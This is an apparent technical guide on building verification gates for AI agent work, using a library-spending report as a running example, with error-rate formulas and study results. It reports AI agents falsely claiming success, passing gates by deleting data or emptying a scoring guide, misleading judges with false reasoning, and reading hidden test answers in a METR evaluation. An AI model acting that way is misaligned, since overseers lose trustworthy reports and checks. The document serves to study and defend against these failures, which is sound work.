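If someone writes the criteria after seeing the work, the work influences the criteria. An agent that found figures for only nine cities could decide that nine are enough. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026), an operator sets the condition for success before the agent receives the task. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a document for software that lists what the program must guarantee and what evidence would support each guarantee. An agent may draft the document, but a person approves it before any code exists. Anything unclear in the specification is listed there as an open question. In Anthropic's application builder, the worker and the evaluator agree on the criteria in advance.

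Showing the worker the criteria helps but doesn't replace the gate. Orzechowski and colleagues had seven models copy a file to another site of a distributed storage service within 30 seconds. With the original prompt, 23 of 56 runs failed. When the prompt also included the exact target, the condition, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking, only 8 failed. The agents still reported success in 6 of those 8.

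A worker can break a rule that appears only in the prompt and still pass the gate. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a bookkeeping gate that required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. The prompt forbade deleting transactions, but the gate didn't check for deletions. An agent could therefore pass by deleting every transaction, because an empty ledger has zero debits, zero credits and no uncategorized transactions.

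### Make each criterion observable

An evaluator can't decide whether figures are "reliable" until someone specifies what to look at. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), on automating governance reviews, gives "review an architecture" as an example of a task too broad to assess. It replaces this with a task that names the submitted design, the network and recovery requirements to compare it with, and the kind of decision to return. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) goes further, recording expected and forbidden outcomes, earlier behaviour that must keep working, choices left to the programmer, and a check that a program can run.

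For the library report, the criteria might look like this.

| Gate | Criterion | What decides it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Complete | All ten cities have a 2025 spending figure and a 2025 population | Program |
| Research | Supported | The linked page gives that figure for that city and year | Program finds the number, model judge reads the passage |
| Spreadsheet | Faithful | Every input cell equals the accepted research figure | Program |
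| Spreadsheet | Correct | A separate calculation gives the same spending per resident | Program |
| Report | Consistent | Every number in the text matches a spreadsheet cell | Program |
| Report | Justified | The figures support each conclusion | Model judge, then a person |

An observable criterion can still accept work when the thing to check is missing. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 gates in their own catalogue of agent loops that did this, as the bookkeeping gate did. All had passed code review because each condition in them was reasonable. The fix is to check that the thing exists before testing anything else about it. For example, without the completeness criterion, an empty list of cities would satisfy the rule that every figure has a source.

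The worker agent may also supply the value that the evaluator reads. If the worker fills in a column headed "source checked", a gate that looks for "yes" in that column tests only what the worker wrote, so the evaluator has to open the source page itself.

### Use the cheapest check that can decide

The kinds of check differ in what evidence they use, and therefore in which errors they can detect.

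| Kind of check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format and type | An empty cell, or text where a number belongs | A wrong number in the right format |
| Compilers and tests | Code that doesn't build or gives a wrong result in a test | Errors in cases that no test covers |
| Re-reading the environment | A file or change that the agent claimed but didn't make | Later changes, and properties that the check doesn't read |
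| Source checks | A figure that the cited page doesn't contain | An error in the source, or a figure that measures something else |
| Model judges | An unsupported conclusion or misleading wording | Facts outside the material they receive, and plausible but false claims |
| People | A result that doesn't serve its purpose | Errors in material that they have no time to read |

Programmatic checks should run first, and a model judge should read only work that passes them. In Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a report on systems that rewrite their own prompts, a program's rejection overrides a model's approval, never the reverse. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if acceptance requires approval from both the program and the judge, adding the judge can't let through any work the program alone would have stopped, so the only errors it can add are false rejections.

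A judge can also show which fixed checks are missing. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, the agent once submitted a placeholder instead of an answer. All seven fixed checks on answers accepted it, but the judge caught it. A new check for that placeholder took three lines of code, so later runs could detect it without a model call.

Orzechowski and colleagues compared several of these checks on the same runs. Besides copying a file, the agents had to delete one from every site. The storage service accepts such requests immediately but takes time to carry them out. The researchers decided which runs had succeeded by reading the service's state repeatedly until the deadline.

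| Basis for accepting the work | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No failed calls or health alarms | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| A model that reads the agent's record | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One reading of the service when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The model judge let no failure through, but it also accepted none of the 40 successful deletions. It had only the record of the agent's actions, which often couldn't show whether the change had taken effect. Of the agents' 21 false reports about copies, 20 came after the agent had read something back from the service. Some agents ignored what they read, while others mistook a successfully submitted transfer for a completed one.

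An evaluator should check a state several times if it can change back, because even an accurate reading can mislead. In a test in *Incident-Arena* (2026), a program outside the agent's reach restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as fixed after a test write succeeded in the short gap before the fault returned. The outcome checks failed all 11 runs.

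Orzechowski and colleagues then turned repeated readings into an enforced gate and used it in 112 new copying runs, half of them with an artificial delay. A failed run could recover, for instance by waiting longer or running the agent again. The gate accepted 109 runs, and later readings contradicted none of them. The other three ended unverified. For the two models with recorded charges, the gate added 5 to 17% to spending on model use.

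### Why a fixed check passes some wrong work

A deterministic check always gives the same result for the same input. It tests only the condition someone wrote, so it misses any error that leaves that condition true. The storage gate, for example, compared file sizes and would have accepted a copy of the right size with the wrong contents.

One of Afoud and Wu's questions shows how such errors get through. It asked for the son of the navigator who, sailing for England, explored the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The agent correctly found Esparza's birthplace in Mexico, then named the wrong navigator, Giovanni Battista Caviglia. Asked next who had explored the east coast of "the region" in that result, it answered James Cook. Every intermediate answer was of the expected type and appeared in a retrieved passage, so each passed the checks on its own step. A check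 that compared the steps would have detected that one subtask returned a person where the next needed a place.

Software tests have the same limit. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported that it was done. But the requested pull request tracked a different branch in another copy of the repository, which no test checked. Tests can also conflict with the written criteria. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a benchmark that rewarded a program even though it violated the acceptance condition stated in the task. A separate verifier produced a runnable counterexample.

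Bhardwaj and colleagues found a less obvious example in a gate that was supposed to catch invented legal citations. The gate took the abbreviations of law reports from a reference file, searched the document for citations that used them, and looked up each match. An invented citation to a report missing from the file never matched the search, so the gate accepted the document without checking that citation.

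In the library example, suppose a city's page gives both the planned budget for 2025 and the amount spent, and the agent copies the budget. The number is on the page, for the right city and year, so a program that searches for it will accept it. A model judge that reads the surrounding sentence could catch the error if the criterion is that only actual spending counts.

### Set a threshold for each criterion

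Many evaluations combine their criteria into one score. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research agents, divides the total weight of the criteria a report meets by the weight of all the criteria. This is useful for comparing reports, but it lets a high score on one criterion offset failure on another. Suppose the library report is graded on five equally weighted criteria. It gets full marks on four, but only 8 of its 20 researched figures match their sources, so it scores 0.4 on the fifth. Its average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.4)/5 = 0.88, which would pass a threshold of 0.8 even though most of the figures don't match their sources.

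A gate should require every criterion to reach its own threshold. If sᵢ is the score on criterion i and tᵢ is the lowest acceptable score, the gate accepts the work only when sᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every i. For example, all 20 figures in a report must match their sources, while its writing might need only three points out of five for clarity.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, combines both methods. Most criteria contribute to a weighted score, but 14 of its 100 tasks also have unweighted conditions. One is that the agent must leave the repository's own tests unchanged. A run that violates this condition scores zero, however good the rest of the work is.

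*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) offers some evidence that explicit rules for combining criteria improve a model judge's scores. Its method fixes in advance how the verdicts on individual criteria interact, including which requirements other strengths can't offset. On all four datasets where the judge scored single answers, the method agreed with the reference scores more often than a weighted sum did. The comparison tested the method as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of separate thresholds.

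### Decide what happens when there is no verdict

An evaluator may time out, return something unreadable or lack the evidence to decide. The harness needs a rule for each case, because a default can turn a broken check into a pass. Wahi describes a system in which one model rated code from 1 to 5 and a second rewrote the first model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ones. The second model replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The first model then returned text without ratings, and the harness filled in a 3 for every quality. Those 3s were closer to the human average, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the harness adopted the empty guide.

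The opposite default also causes problems. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a system in which a network outage once produced 109 recorded failures. The system now marks such cases as inconclusive because they provide no evidence about the quality of the work.

A gate needs at least three verdicts: accept, reject and undecided. Only "accept" lets the work through. "Reject" sends it back to the worker with a reason, and "undecided" means the evaluator needs to be repaired or replaced. A file that won't open could call for either of the last two, so Bhardwaj and colleagues decide by who was responsible for the file. If the worker had to produce it, the gate rejects the work. If the file belongs to the gate, the verdict is "undecided", because the worker can't fix the problem by trying again. Before they adopted this rule, 24 of their checking programs treated an empty or malformed file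 from the worker as a fault in the gate and ended the run, even though the worker could have corrected the file.

| Event in the library example | Verdict | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| The spreadsheet is missing, empty or unreadable | Reject | Return it to the agent with the reason |
| The gate's list of the ten cities won't open | Undecided | Stop and alert the operator |
| A cited website is temporarily down | Undecided | Try again later |
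| The model judge times out or returns no readable verdict | Undecided | Ask once more, then ask a person |
| The agent gave no source for a figure | Reject | Ask the agent for a source |

Model judges need an explicit way to say that they can't assess something. *Autorubric* (2026), a tool for evaluation with written criteria, gives the judge this option and asks about each criterion in a separate call. In *AgentProofBench* (2026), which tests programs that check the work of web agents, a program returns "unknown" when it can't decide, and the harness records "error" when the program crashes, exceeds its limits or returns malformed output. Without such rules, unfinished work can receive credit. An audit in *OmniStepBench* (2026) found 143 positive scores from a model judge that the evidence didn't support, including some for runs that had timed out.

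### Before an action, after a step and at the end

Only a gate before an action can prevent an external effect. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a person approves every irreversible call by default, and the harness skips approval only for what someone has already verified. The library agent would need such a gate before it emailed its report to the ten cities.

The evaluator has no result to examine at that point, but it can test whether the action is valid as written. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) measured how well this works for shell commands, the typed instructions that agents use to run programs. The test contained 9,930 commands for 482 programs. A public collection supplied 1,986 valid commands, and the rest were copies altered to have one of four faults: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option, or an invalid short option. The checking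 software looked for the program, had the shell parse the command without running it, and compared the options with the program's help text.

The software caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Looking up the program and parsing the syntax caught half of the errors with no false alarms. The option check caught most of the others. It also caused all 198 false alarms, because the software had failed to extract some real options from the help text. Leaving one ambiguous form of option unchecked reduced false alarms to 7.0% without missing any more errors, though none of the test errors took that form. Althoubi recommends blocking a command if the program doesn't exist or the syntax is broken, and only warning the agent about a suspicious option. Once the software has stored a program's options, a check typically takes about 2.5 milliseconds.

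These rates come from artificial errors. Althoubi collected only 42 commands from a real model, all of them valid, so the study doesn't show what share of an agent's own mistakes the check would catch. Invalid commands are probably also much rarer in practice than in the test, where they made up four fifths of all commands. If 1% of an agent's commands were invalid, a check with the original rates would flag about ten valid commands for every invalid one it caught.

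The second part of the study examines code edits that land in the wrong place without an error message. Althoubi made 640 edits to 224 Python files and determined the correct result of each in advance. When edits specified their location by line number and the file had shifted by one line, 99.1% silently corrupted the file. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time, even in an unchanged file, because some files contained several functions with the same name. Edits that quoted the exact code to replace never landed in the wrong place. If the quoted code was gone or matched in several places, the edit failed with a message the agent could act on. Looser matching let more edits succeed but put 2.3% of single edits and 39% of edits with several parts in the wrong place.

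The same applies to the spreadsheet. An instruction to write a number in cell C7 will overwrite the wrong city's number if someone has inserted a row. If the instruction also names the city and the column heading, the harness can refuse it when they don't match the cell's row and column. This kind of check can't detect a wrong number.

A gate after a step can check the result while there is still little to redo. *StateGate* (2026), a system for long chains of agent work, has a gate at the end of its code-analysis stage that counts the files the agent has actually saved. Another gate, before final verification, confirms that every step left its evidence. Its harness also gives the agent only the instructions and tools for the current stage, so the agent can't skip ahead. The library harness could likewise withhold the spreadsheet tool until the research gate accepts all 20 figures.

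A gate at the end is still necessary, because correct steps can add up to a wrong result. Afoud and Wu give the example of a software repair in which every edit passes its own tests, but the edits together break three older ones. *RUIBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents control robots, similarly found that automatically retrying failed actions didn't increase the number of tasks completed, although it reduced the share of failed runs that ended with a claim of success from 87.5% to 75.0%.

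In the library example, every figure may pass the research gate and every formula may pass the spreadsheet gate, yet the report may still rank the cities by total spending instead of the requested spending per resident. The final gate therefore has to compare the report with the original request, which the harness saved before the agent began, rather than with the agent's later summary of it.

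## Measuring how often the gate is wrong

Any gate in the library example can make mistakes. The false acceptance rate, p, is the share of wrong work that a gate accepts. The false rejection rate, r, is the share of correct work that it rejects. A builder who knows both rates and how often the worker makes mistakes can estimate how reliable a run will be.

### How much wrong work gets through

Suppose the worker gets a piece of work wrong with probability e = 0.10, and the gate has p = 0.20 and r = 0.10. On average, 1,000 attempts would turn out as follows.

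| | Gate accepts | Gate rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong work | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Correct work | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

Of the 830 accepted pieces, 20 are wrong, or 2.4%. In general, an attempt is wrong and gets through with probability ep, and is correct and gets through with probability (1 − e)(1 − r). The chance that an accepted piece is wrong is therefore

q = ep / (ep + (1 − e)(1 − r))

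The denominator is the chance that an attempt passes at all. If the worker tries again after every rejection until something passes, the expected number of attempts is

1 / (ep + (1 − e)(1 − r))

which is about 1.2 in the example. Zhao and colleagues prove both formulas and show that a chain of n gated steps is entirely correct with probability (1 − q)^n. With a gate after every step, a 50-step run succeeds about 30% of the time. Without gates it succeeds 0.5% of the time, since 0.9^50 ≈ 0.005.

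The two error rates have very different effects. The table keeps e at 0.10 and varies the gate.

| p | r | Accepted work that is wrong (q) | Attempts per step | 50-step runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.4% | 1.20 | 30% |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 2.3% | 1.14 | 31% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.2% | 1.22 | 54% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.8% | 1.57 | 67% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 10% | 1.11 | 0.5% |

Halving p raises the success rate from 30% to 54%, while halving r barely changes it, because a false acceptance usually makes the run fail and a false rejection leads to another attempt. For 90% of these runs to succeed with r at 0.10, p would have to be about 0.017.

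The gate in the last row accepts 90% of wrong work and 90% of correct work, so it achieves nothing. Writing the formula as odds shows why:

q/(1 − q) = e/(1 − e) × p/(1 − r)

The gate multiplies the worker's odds of error by p/(1 − r). When p equals 1 − r, accepted work is wrong as often as unchecked work, and when p is larger, it is wrong more often. A low false rejection rate alone doesn't show that a gate is good, since an evaluator that approves everything has r = 0.

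These results assume that attempts are independent, that e, p and r stay the same from step to step, and that the worker can retry without limit. Real retries often repeat the same mistake, and if the worker cannot do a step, any work that passes is wrong. A second evaluator would multiply the odds by its own ratio only if its errors were independent of the first evaluator's. The formulas also assume that every wrong piece is equally likely to pass. Zhao and colleagues give a broader version in which that likelihood can depend on the content. In that version, p is an average over the errors the worker actually makes, so an estimate of p from other kinds of error may be far off.

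### Testing the gate with known answers

To measure p, the builder copies finished work known to be correct, puts one error in each copy, and counts how many copies the gate accepts. In the library example, one copy might contain a planned budget instead of actual spending, another a population figure for the wrong year, and a third two cities' figures swapped. To measure r, the builder mixes in correct work and counts how much of it the gate rejects. The evaluator must not be able to tell from file names, order or edit history which items contain errors.

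*Veritas* (2026) applies this method to the checking programs of several agent benchmarks. It makes corrupted candidates from the reference solutions, for example by cutting the work short, dropping a line, or replacing the first ≥ in a source file with >. The tests of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, accepted 44 of 133 such candidates. That would put p at 33%, but a planted error counts only if someone has confirmed that it changes the result, and 15 of the 44 had exactly the same effect as the reference solution. Excluding those 15 leaves 29 of 118, or 25%.

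On τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the checks accepted about half of the runs in which an agent skipped one required step or got one value off by one. Terminal-Bench's tests also rejected correct work. In the researchers' own environment, the reference solutions failed the tests on 22 of 66 tasks and produced no verdict on 10 more. The environment may have caused some of those failures, but a gate running there would still have rejected the work.

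The correct items should include work that differs from the reference solution. A gate that accepts only close copies of the reference would reject none of the correct items if they were all such copies. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 33 studies of how researchers judge code fixes, cite one study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their code from the developer's patch. (A patch is a set of changes to a program's code.)

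### How many items a test needs

Suppose the gate accepts none of 30 planted errors. A gate with a false acceptance rate of p would do this with probability (1 − p)^30, which is 5% when p is 9.5%. The test therefore rules out only rates above about 9.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. The success rate of the 50-step run in the example could still be anywhere from 56% to 100%. If the gate accepts 3 of the 30, its false acceptance rate could be as high as 24%.

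With no acceptances in n planted errors, the upper limit on p is roughly 3/n. Showing that p is below 5% takes 59 errors with no acceptances. Showing that it is below the 1.7% in the earlier example takes about 175, and below 1% takes 299. These numbers also assume that the items are independent. Thirty copies of one mistake in different cells of a spreadsheet provide little more evidence than one copy.

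The same limits apply to r. Wu, Feng and colleagues report that a checker called PATCH-SIM, which compares how a program behaves before and after a repair, rejected 62 of 110 incorrect machine-generated patches and none of 29 correct ones. But 0 in 29 is compatible with a false rejection rate of almost 10%, and on 194 patches written by developers, the checker rejected 16, or 8.2%. It rejected some of those because they changed the order in which the program ran its instructions.

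### Why planted errors can be too easy

The easiest errors to plant are small slips in otherwise finished work, but real errors often take other forms. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 patches by coding agents that had passed a benchmark's tests but failed stricter ones. In 47 the logic was wrong, and in 35 the fix covered the main case but missed others. Only one had an off-by-one error. This is partly because the original tests had already removed the errors they could catch, but the errors that remained are the ones an improved gate has to find.

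A planted error may also contradict the rest of the work, which is left unchanged. If someone changes one population figure in a finished library report, the text no longer matches the spreadsheet. When the agent misreads the source at the start, it uses the wrong figure throughout, so the text and spreadsheet still match. A better test changes the figure at the research stage and lets the agent finish the report from there.

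Mistakes saved from earlier runs make the best planted errors, but they too become outdated, because a new model makes different mistakes. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe a retest of nine patch checkers on 1,988 patches from a different repair tool, in which checkers that relied on similarity or training did worse than before. The builder should repeat the measurement after changing the worker, the task or the evaluator.

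### Inspecting accepted work

Once the gate is in use, inspectors can measure q directly, on the errors the worker really makes, by checking a random sample of accepted work. At q = 2.4%, a sample of 100 pieces would contain no wrong piece about 9% of the time, so one clean sample is weak evidence and the inspections have to continue. If inspectors also check a sample of rejected work, they can estimate r, and they can then combine the two samples to estimate p. In the example with 1,000 attempts, they would estimate that the gate accepted about 20 wrong pieces and rejected 80, which makes p 20%.

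The sample has to be random. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports on 77 patches that had passed their tests but behaved differently from the reference solution. Inspectors found 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. Because the sample contained only suspicious patches, its error rate can't be applied to all accepted work. The undecided cases also mean that the share of wrong patches among the 77 could be anything from 29% to 95%. Inspectors need an "undecided" verdict too, and the builder should report how often they use it.

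People also disagree with each other. In another study that Wu, Feng and colleagues describe, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches and all agreed on only 118.

Errors that inspectors confirm can become new checks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used two families of language model to look for wrong patches that had passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks. It turned the confirmed counterexamples into 493 new tests, and kept a test only if the reference solution and every patch not labelled wrong passed it. Two of the researchers then judged 15 of the supposedly wrong patches without seeing the models' verdicts. One agreed with the models on 10 and the other on 12, so some of the new tests may reject correct patches.

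### Test suites err in both directions

Builders often treat a test suite as the most dependable evaluator for code. The best evidence on how often test suites misjudge code concerns SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a real bug report or request, and its tests come from the change that developers made in response. The developers wrote those tests to check their own solution, but the benchmark uses them to judge every agent's solution.

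OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. OpenAI's summary says the tests in these faulty tasks reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task left open. One test imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

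OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. Faulty tests can cause a model to fail, so the rate of faulty tasks is probably lower in the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, the tasks the audit found faulty would make up about 16% of the 500.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by humans marked 200 tasks as broken, and engineers marked 249. An independent audit of the full set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI found that some tests were too strict and others were so weak that they could let an incomplete solution pass. The engineers named weak tests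 as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

Other studies looked for wrong patches among those the tests had accepted. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The model first wrote tests for untested code near each fix. It then wrote subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and further tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed before. In one task, a program had to convert a password to text before using it. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

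GPT-5's initial tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 190 tasks. Covering more of the relevant code raised this to 198, and tests aimed at patches with planted errors raised it to 251.

Stricter tests can also reject correct work. Before publishing their results, Yu and colleagues found that their new tests enforced details of the reference solution on 53 of the 500 tasks, and corrected or removed those tests. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu, Feng and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks with a faulty test, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected. Adding a test that every patch must pass can only shrink the set of accepted patches, so p can fall and r can rise. The builder has to measure both again after each addition.

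The estimates of how much accepted work is wrong vary widely, partly because each study used a different standard.

| Source | Work accepted by tests | Standard for "wrong" | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | 877 patches from three systems | All developer tests, plus inspection of a sample | 11.0% (estimate) |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 patches from 30 agents | Stricter generated tests | 19.8% |
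| Study described by Wu, Feng and colleagues | 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed generated tests | Hidden benchmark tests | 21.8% |
| Same study | 176 patches by GPT-4o that passed generated tests | Hidden benchmark tests | 33.0% |

All four figures are values of q and depend on how good the agents were. Calculating p would also require the number of wrong patches the tests stopped.

The study behind the last two rows most closely resembles an agent's own gate, because a model wrote the tests and the agent could use the results to revise its patch. After revision, more patches passed the generated tests, but the share of those passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose to 25.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 35.9% for GPT-4o. If a worker can revise its work against a gate's tests, the builder should measure q with separate tests that the worker cannot see.

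METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would decline about half of the agents' patches that pass the tests. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The researchers mixed in human-written patches known to be good, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*, and METR adjusted its figure for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The figure is not an estimate of how many patches were incorrect, because maintainers consider more than whether code works and the agents had no chance to respond to comments.

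### Setting a threshold for repeated scores

A model judge often gives a score, and the builder has to choose the threshold at which the harness rejects the work. A stricter threshold lowers p and raises r. When the judge scores a run after every step, each score adds a chance of rejecting a run that would have succeeded. If each of 20 steps has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of good runs would have at least one.

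Calibrated scores, where half of the runs scored at 0.5 succeed, for example, don't help enough. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, scaled here to 100,000 runs. The judge scores 99,000 runs at 0.005, and 495 of those succeed. It scores the other 1,000 at 0.5, and 500 of those succeed. Even a threshold as low as 0.01 would reject 495 of the 995 good runs.

Their method, E-valuator, tests the hypothesis that the run will end with a correct result. After step t, it uses all the scores so far, S₁ to Sₜ, to calculate

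Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ)

where p₀ is the probability density of those scores among failed runs and p₁ is their density among successful ones. A value of 8 means that the scores are eight times as likely in a run that fails. The method flags the run as soon as Mₜ exceeds a fixed threshold.

E-valuator sets the threshold using past successful runs. It records the highest value that Mₜ reached in each run, then picks a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. Each maximum covers every step of its run, so a long run does not get extra chances of a false alarm. The builder chooses α and δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of past runs, at most a share α of successful runs will ever be flagged. This requires at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) successful past runs, which means 29 runs for α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, by the same arithmetic as for the planted errors.

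Nobody knows p₀ and p₁ exactly, so the method estimates their ratio from a separate set of past runs. The guarantee holds even if the estimate is poor, though the method will then catch fewer failures. Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and questions, with three agents. The table gives results with false alarms limited to 40% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

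| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own score, with a threshold of 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Judge's own score, with a threshold set from past runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator kept false alarms within the chosen limit on all six sets. It also tended to flag failures sooner than the other methods. On the MATH problems, with a false-alarm limit of 30%, it took 5.5 steps on average to flag a failure, compared with at least 6.8 for the others. In one setting on MATH, stopping flagged runs cut the number of tokens by 16% but reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%.

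The guarantee assumes that future successful runs resemble the past ones, so a new model or a new kind of task requires new calibration runs. Someone must also judge the outcomes of those runs correctly. If the harness sends flagged work back for another attempt, the calibration runs should include retries, because scores may follow a different pattern after a retry.

For a gate, the main limitation is that the guarantee covers only false rejections. A judge with uninformative scores would satisfy it while letting nearly every failed run through. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can swap the two hypotheses to limit missed failures instead. The builder then needs enough past failed runs to set the threshold.

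## What the evaluator must be independent of

A gate's error rates depend partly on what the evaluator shares with the worker. Suppose the evaluator of the library report is a model from another company, but it reads the worker's notes instead of the cities' web pages. If the notes describe a planned budget as actual spending, the evaluator will probably accept the figure despite its different training, because its information still comes from the worker.

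An evaluator can be independent of the worker in one respect and dependent on it in others. Each kind of independence prevents a different failure, and the builder has to arrange and test each one separately.

### The worker's conversation

The easiest way to get a review is to ask the agent, right after it finishes, whether its work is correct. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared this with showing the same work to the same model in a new conversation. They tested ten models on coding and computer-use tasks and found that models often rated their work more leniently in the conversation that had produced it.

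In one test, GPT-5 wrote patches for SWE-bench tasks and rated how likely each was to be correct. When it gave the ratings in a new conversation, it rated a patch that passed the tests higher than one that failed in about 99% of comparisons. This fell to 92% when it was asked for the rating later in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote the patch and the rating in a single response. Compared with the new conversation, ratings rose mainly for wrong patches, so a gate that uses a follow-up question would accept more wrong work.

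The bias appeared when the patch was in the model's own earlier turn. Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the patch usually changed the score by less than half a point out of ten. Deleting the author's name therefore doesn't fix the bias, and giving the model more room to reason didn't consistently help either. The harness has to open a new conversation for every verdict and include only what the evaluator needs. This costs somewhat more than a follow-up question because the provider can't reuse the text it has already processed.

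The builder can check for the bias by having the evaluator rate the same work both ways, but the work must come from the worker itself. Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished GPT-5's good patches from bad ones about 99% of the time in every format, so a test that used another model's patches would have missed the problem. Khullar and colleagues used short exchanges, so their results don't show how large the effect is after hundreds of steps.

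### The worker's account of the evidence

A new conversation can still contain the worker's own description of what it did. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how much such descriptions affect a judge's verdict, using 800 records of agents at work on websites. The researchers rewrote the agents' stated reasoning and left the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one record, an agent had to book a stay from March 30 but clicked on March 31. The judge had identified the error, but it changed its verdict to success after the researchers rewrote the reasoning to say that the date was right.

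Across the records, agent reasoning that falsely claimed progress raised the false acceptance rate of GPT-4o and one other judge by 20 to 30 percentage points. Warning GPT-4o not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced its increase from 27 points to 18. An honest agent can cause the same problem if it is mistaken, as some agents in the file storage tests were.

An evaluator can avoid relying on the worker's account by collecting the evidence itself. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes an evaluator that runs as a separate process, outside the worker's session, with its own tools for reading the operational database, the version history, the web statistics and an append-only ledger. If the worker writes that a figure has improved, the evaluator looks up the figure. The worker may review its results first, but only the evaluator can close a cycle of work.

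A record of the worker's actions may not show the final state, so before verification starts, *Agent-as-a-Verifier* collects both the record and the environment the worker leaves behind.

A builder can test this property by changing the account while keeping the evidence fixed. In the library example, the builder could add the note "audited spending" next to a budget figure. If the verdict changes, the evaluator is relying on the note.

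### Who writes the acceptance criteria

A worker that writes its own criteria can leave out whatever it failed to do, as the library agent would if it settled for nine cities. Another agent can also distort the criteria before the worker starts. In ten of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error arose when a managing agent gave its team a garbled task description or a different task. Any criteria based on that description would also have been wrong. Of the 44 runs in which a verifier gave a wrong verdict, six began with a corrupted handover. In such a run, the verifier can correctly confirm that a solution solves the problem it was given, even though the user posed a different one.

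The criteria should come from the user's original request. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, the model that writes the final criteria never receives the worker's account of its work, and the model that extracts the worker's claims never receives the results of the checks. If a criterion cannot be met, the worker can request a change, but the harness should pass the request to whoever set the task and save the answer as a new version of the criteria.

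To check whether the criteria depend on who wrote them, the builder can give the original request to a person or model that has seen none of the work, ask for a second set of criteria, and compare the two sets. A difference may only mean that the request is ambiguous, but that ambiguity is also worth resolving before the work continues.

### Write access and knowledge of the tests

An agent that can edit the tests, the criteria or the stored verdicts can pass the gate without improving its work. Read access can be enough if the files contain the expected answers.

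METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 while trying to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the task.

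The measured time horizon depends almost entirely on how those runs count.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
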